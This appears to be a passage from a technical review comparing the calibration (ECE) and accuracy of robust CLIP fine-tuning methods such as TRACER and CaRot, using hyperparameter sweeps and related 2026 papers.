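As the weight increases from 0.4 to 5.0, ImageNet ECE worsens from 0.0394 to 0.0631, while OOD ECE improves from 0.0933 to 0.0670. Choosing the weight with the lowest ImageNet ECE would mean using 0.4, which gives a higher OOD ECE than CaRot's. The paper uses 0.9, which isn't the best weight for the shifted sets, so tuning on the test images does not explain TRACER's results.

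CaRot's sweep of the distillation weight showed the same trade-off. ECE is lowest at a weight of 0.4 on ImageNet, 0.5 on ImageNet-R, 1.5 on ImageNet-V2, 2.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, and 5.0 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The test sets fall in the same order when ranked from lowest to highest ECE at the smallest weight, 0.1. The model is presumably overconfident on all of them at that weight, so the more overconfident it is on a test set, the more distillation it takes to correct it.

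A rough estimate again suggests that stronger distillation lowers confidence on all images, and at least as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The estimate assumes that the model is overconfident on ImageNet at a distillation weight of 0.1, underconfident there at 5.0, and overconfident on ObjectNet at both weights. Under these assumptions, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5.0 lowers mean confidence from 0.88 to 0.75 on ImageNet and from 0.75 to 0.65 on ObjectNet.

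At the paper's setting of 0.9, TRACER is probably somewhat underconfident on ImageNet. If so, a temperature fitted on ImageNet would raise its confidence and could worsen its OOD calibration, as it did for CaRot. The paper doesn't report results with temperature scaling.

The second sweep changes how often the teacher updates, which is closer to a direct test of whether the teacher should stay near pretrained CLIP:

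| Steps between updates | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.76 | 0.0446 | 64.07 | 0.0732 |
| 10 | 82.57 | 0.0473 | 64.09 | 0.0710 |
| 100 | 82.54 | 0.0475 | 64.22 | 0.0699 |
| 500 | 82.13 | 0.0524 | 64.12 | 0.0689 |
| 2,500 | 81.38 | 0.0614 | 63.98 | 0.0677 |

Updating the teacher more slowly lowers OOD ECE by up to 0.0055 but raises ImageNet ECE by 0.0168, and OOD accuracy hardly changes. These results support the paper's claim that TRACER, unlike an EMA teacher, does not need a carefully chosen update schedule.

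The sweep may also include a nearly fixed teacher. The density $\kappa$ is very large at the start of training, and infrequent updates add little to offset it. With updates 2,500 steps apart, pretrained CLIP would make up at least 91% of the teacher until the final update under the published formula. This nearly fixed teacher would have the lowest OOD ECE in the table. Its accuracy on the four sets other than ObjectNet is 65.43%, almost the same as TRACER's 65.46% and far above the paper's fixed-teacher baseline. The moving teacher's benefit would then mainly be higher accuracy on ImageNet.

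However, the paper's pseudocode leaves the initial weight $\kappa(\tau_0)$ out of the running total, so the first update would replace the teacher with the current student. This has little effect if the first update comes after one step, but a large one if it comes after 2,500. It is unclear from the results alone which version produced the table.

Changing the shape of $\kappa$ has a similar effect on accuracy. Replacing Beta(0.5, 0.5) with Beta(0.2, 0.2), which puts even more weight on the start and end of training, raises OOD accuracy to 64.22% and lowers ImageNet accuracy to 81.91%. Equal weighting gives 63.22% OOD and 83.09% on ImageNet. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that the U-shaped settings also improve OOD ECE.

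### Other methods from 2026

Other recent work on full fine-tuning also tries to preserve CLIP's structure or limit what the model learns. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) constrain how fine-tuning moves CLIP's vectors. One loss pulls each sample's change towards a weighted average, so that all samples change similarly. Another keeps the match between images and text consistent. They report strong in-distribution, OOD and zero-shot results.

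If every image vector moved the same distance in the same direction and the text vectors stayed fixed, each class's logit would change by an amount that is the same for every image, ignoring the rescaling to length 1. That would favour some classes over others but would not scale up all the logits, which is the change hard labels encourage. The method could therefore limit overconfidence, though this is a conjecture without ECE measurements.

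*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions while fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet. Compared with standard fine-tuning, the penalty improves accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, with both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The improvement remains after averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights. Higher accuracy would reduce overconfidence if the penalty left confidence unchanged, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it did.

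Two papers measure calibration on some of the same sets after prompt tuning, which trains a small set of inputs to CLIP instead of all its weights. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0203 over four shifted sets, compared with 0.0392 for zero-shot CLIP. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests calibration on these four sets.

Both papers evaluate "base" and "novel" classes separately, so their values cannot be compared with TRACER's or CaRot's. The zero-shot ECE in *M-PFT* is also about half of what Oh and colleagues measured on the same four sets. Within its own set-up, though, *M-PFT* is clearly better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, whereas TRACER at its standard setting only matches zero-shot CLIP.
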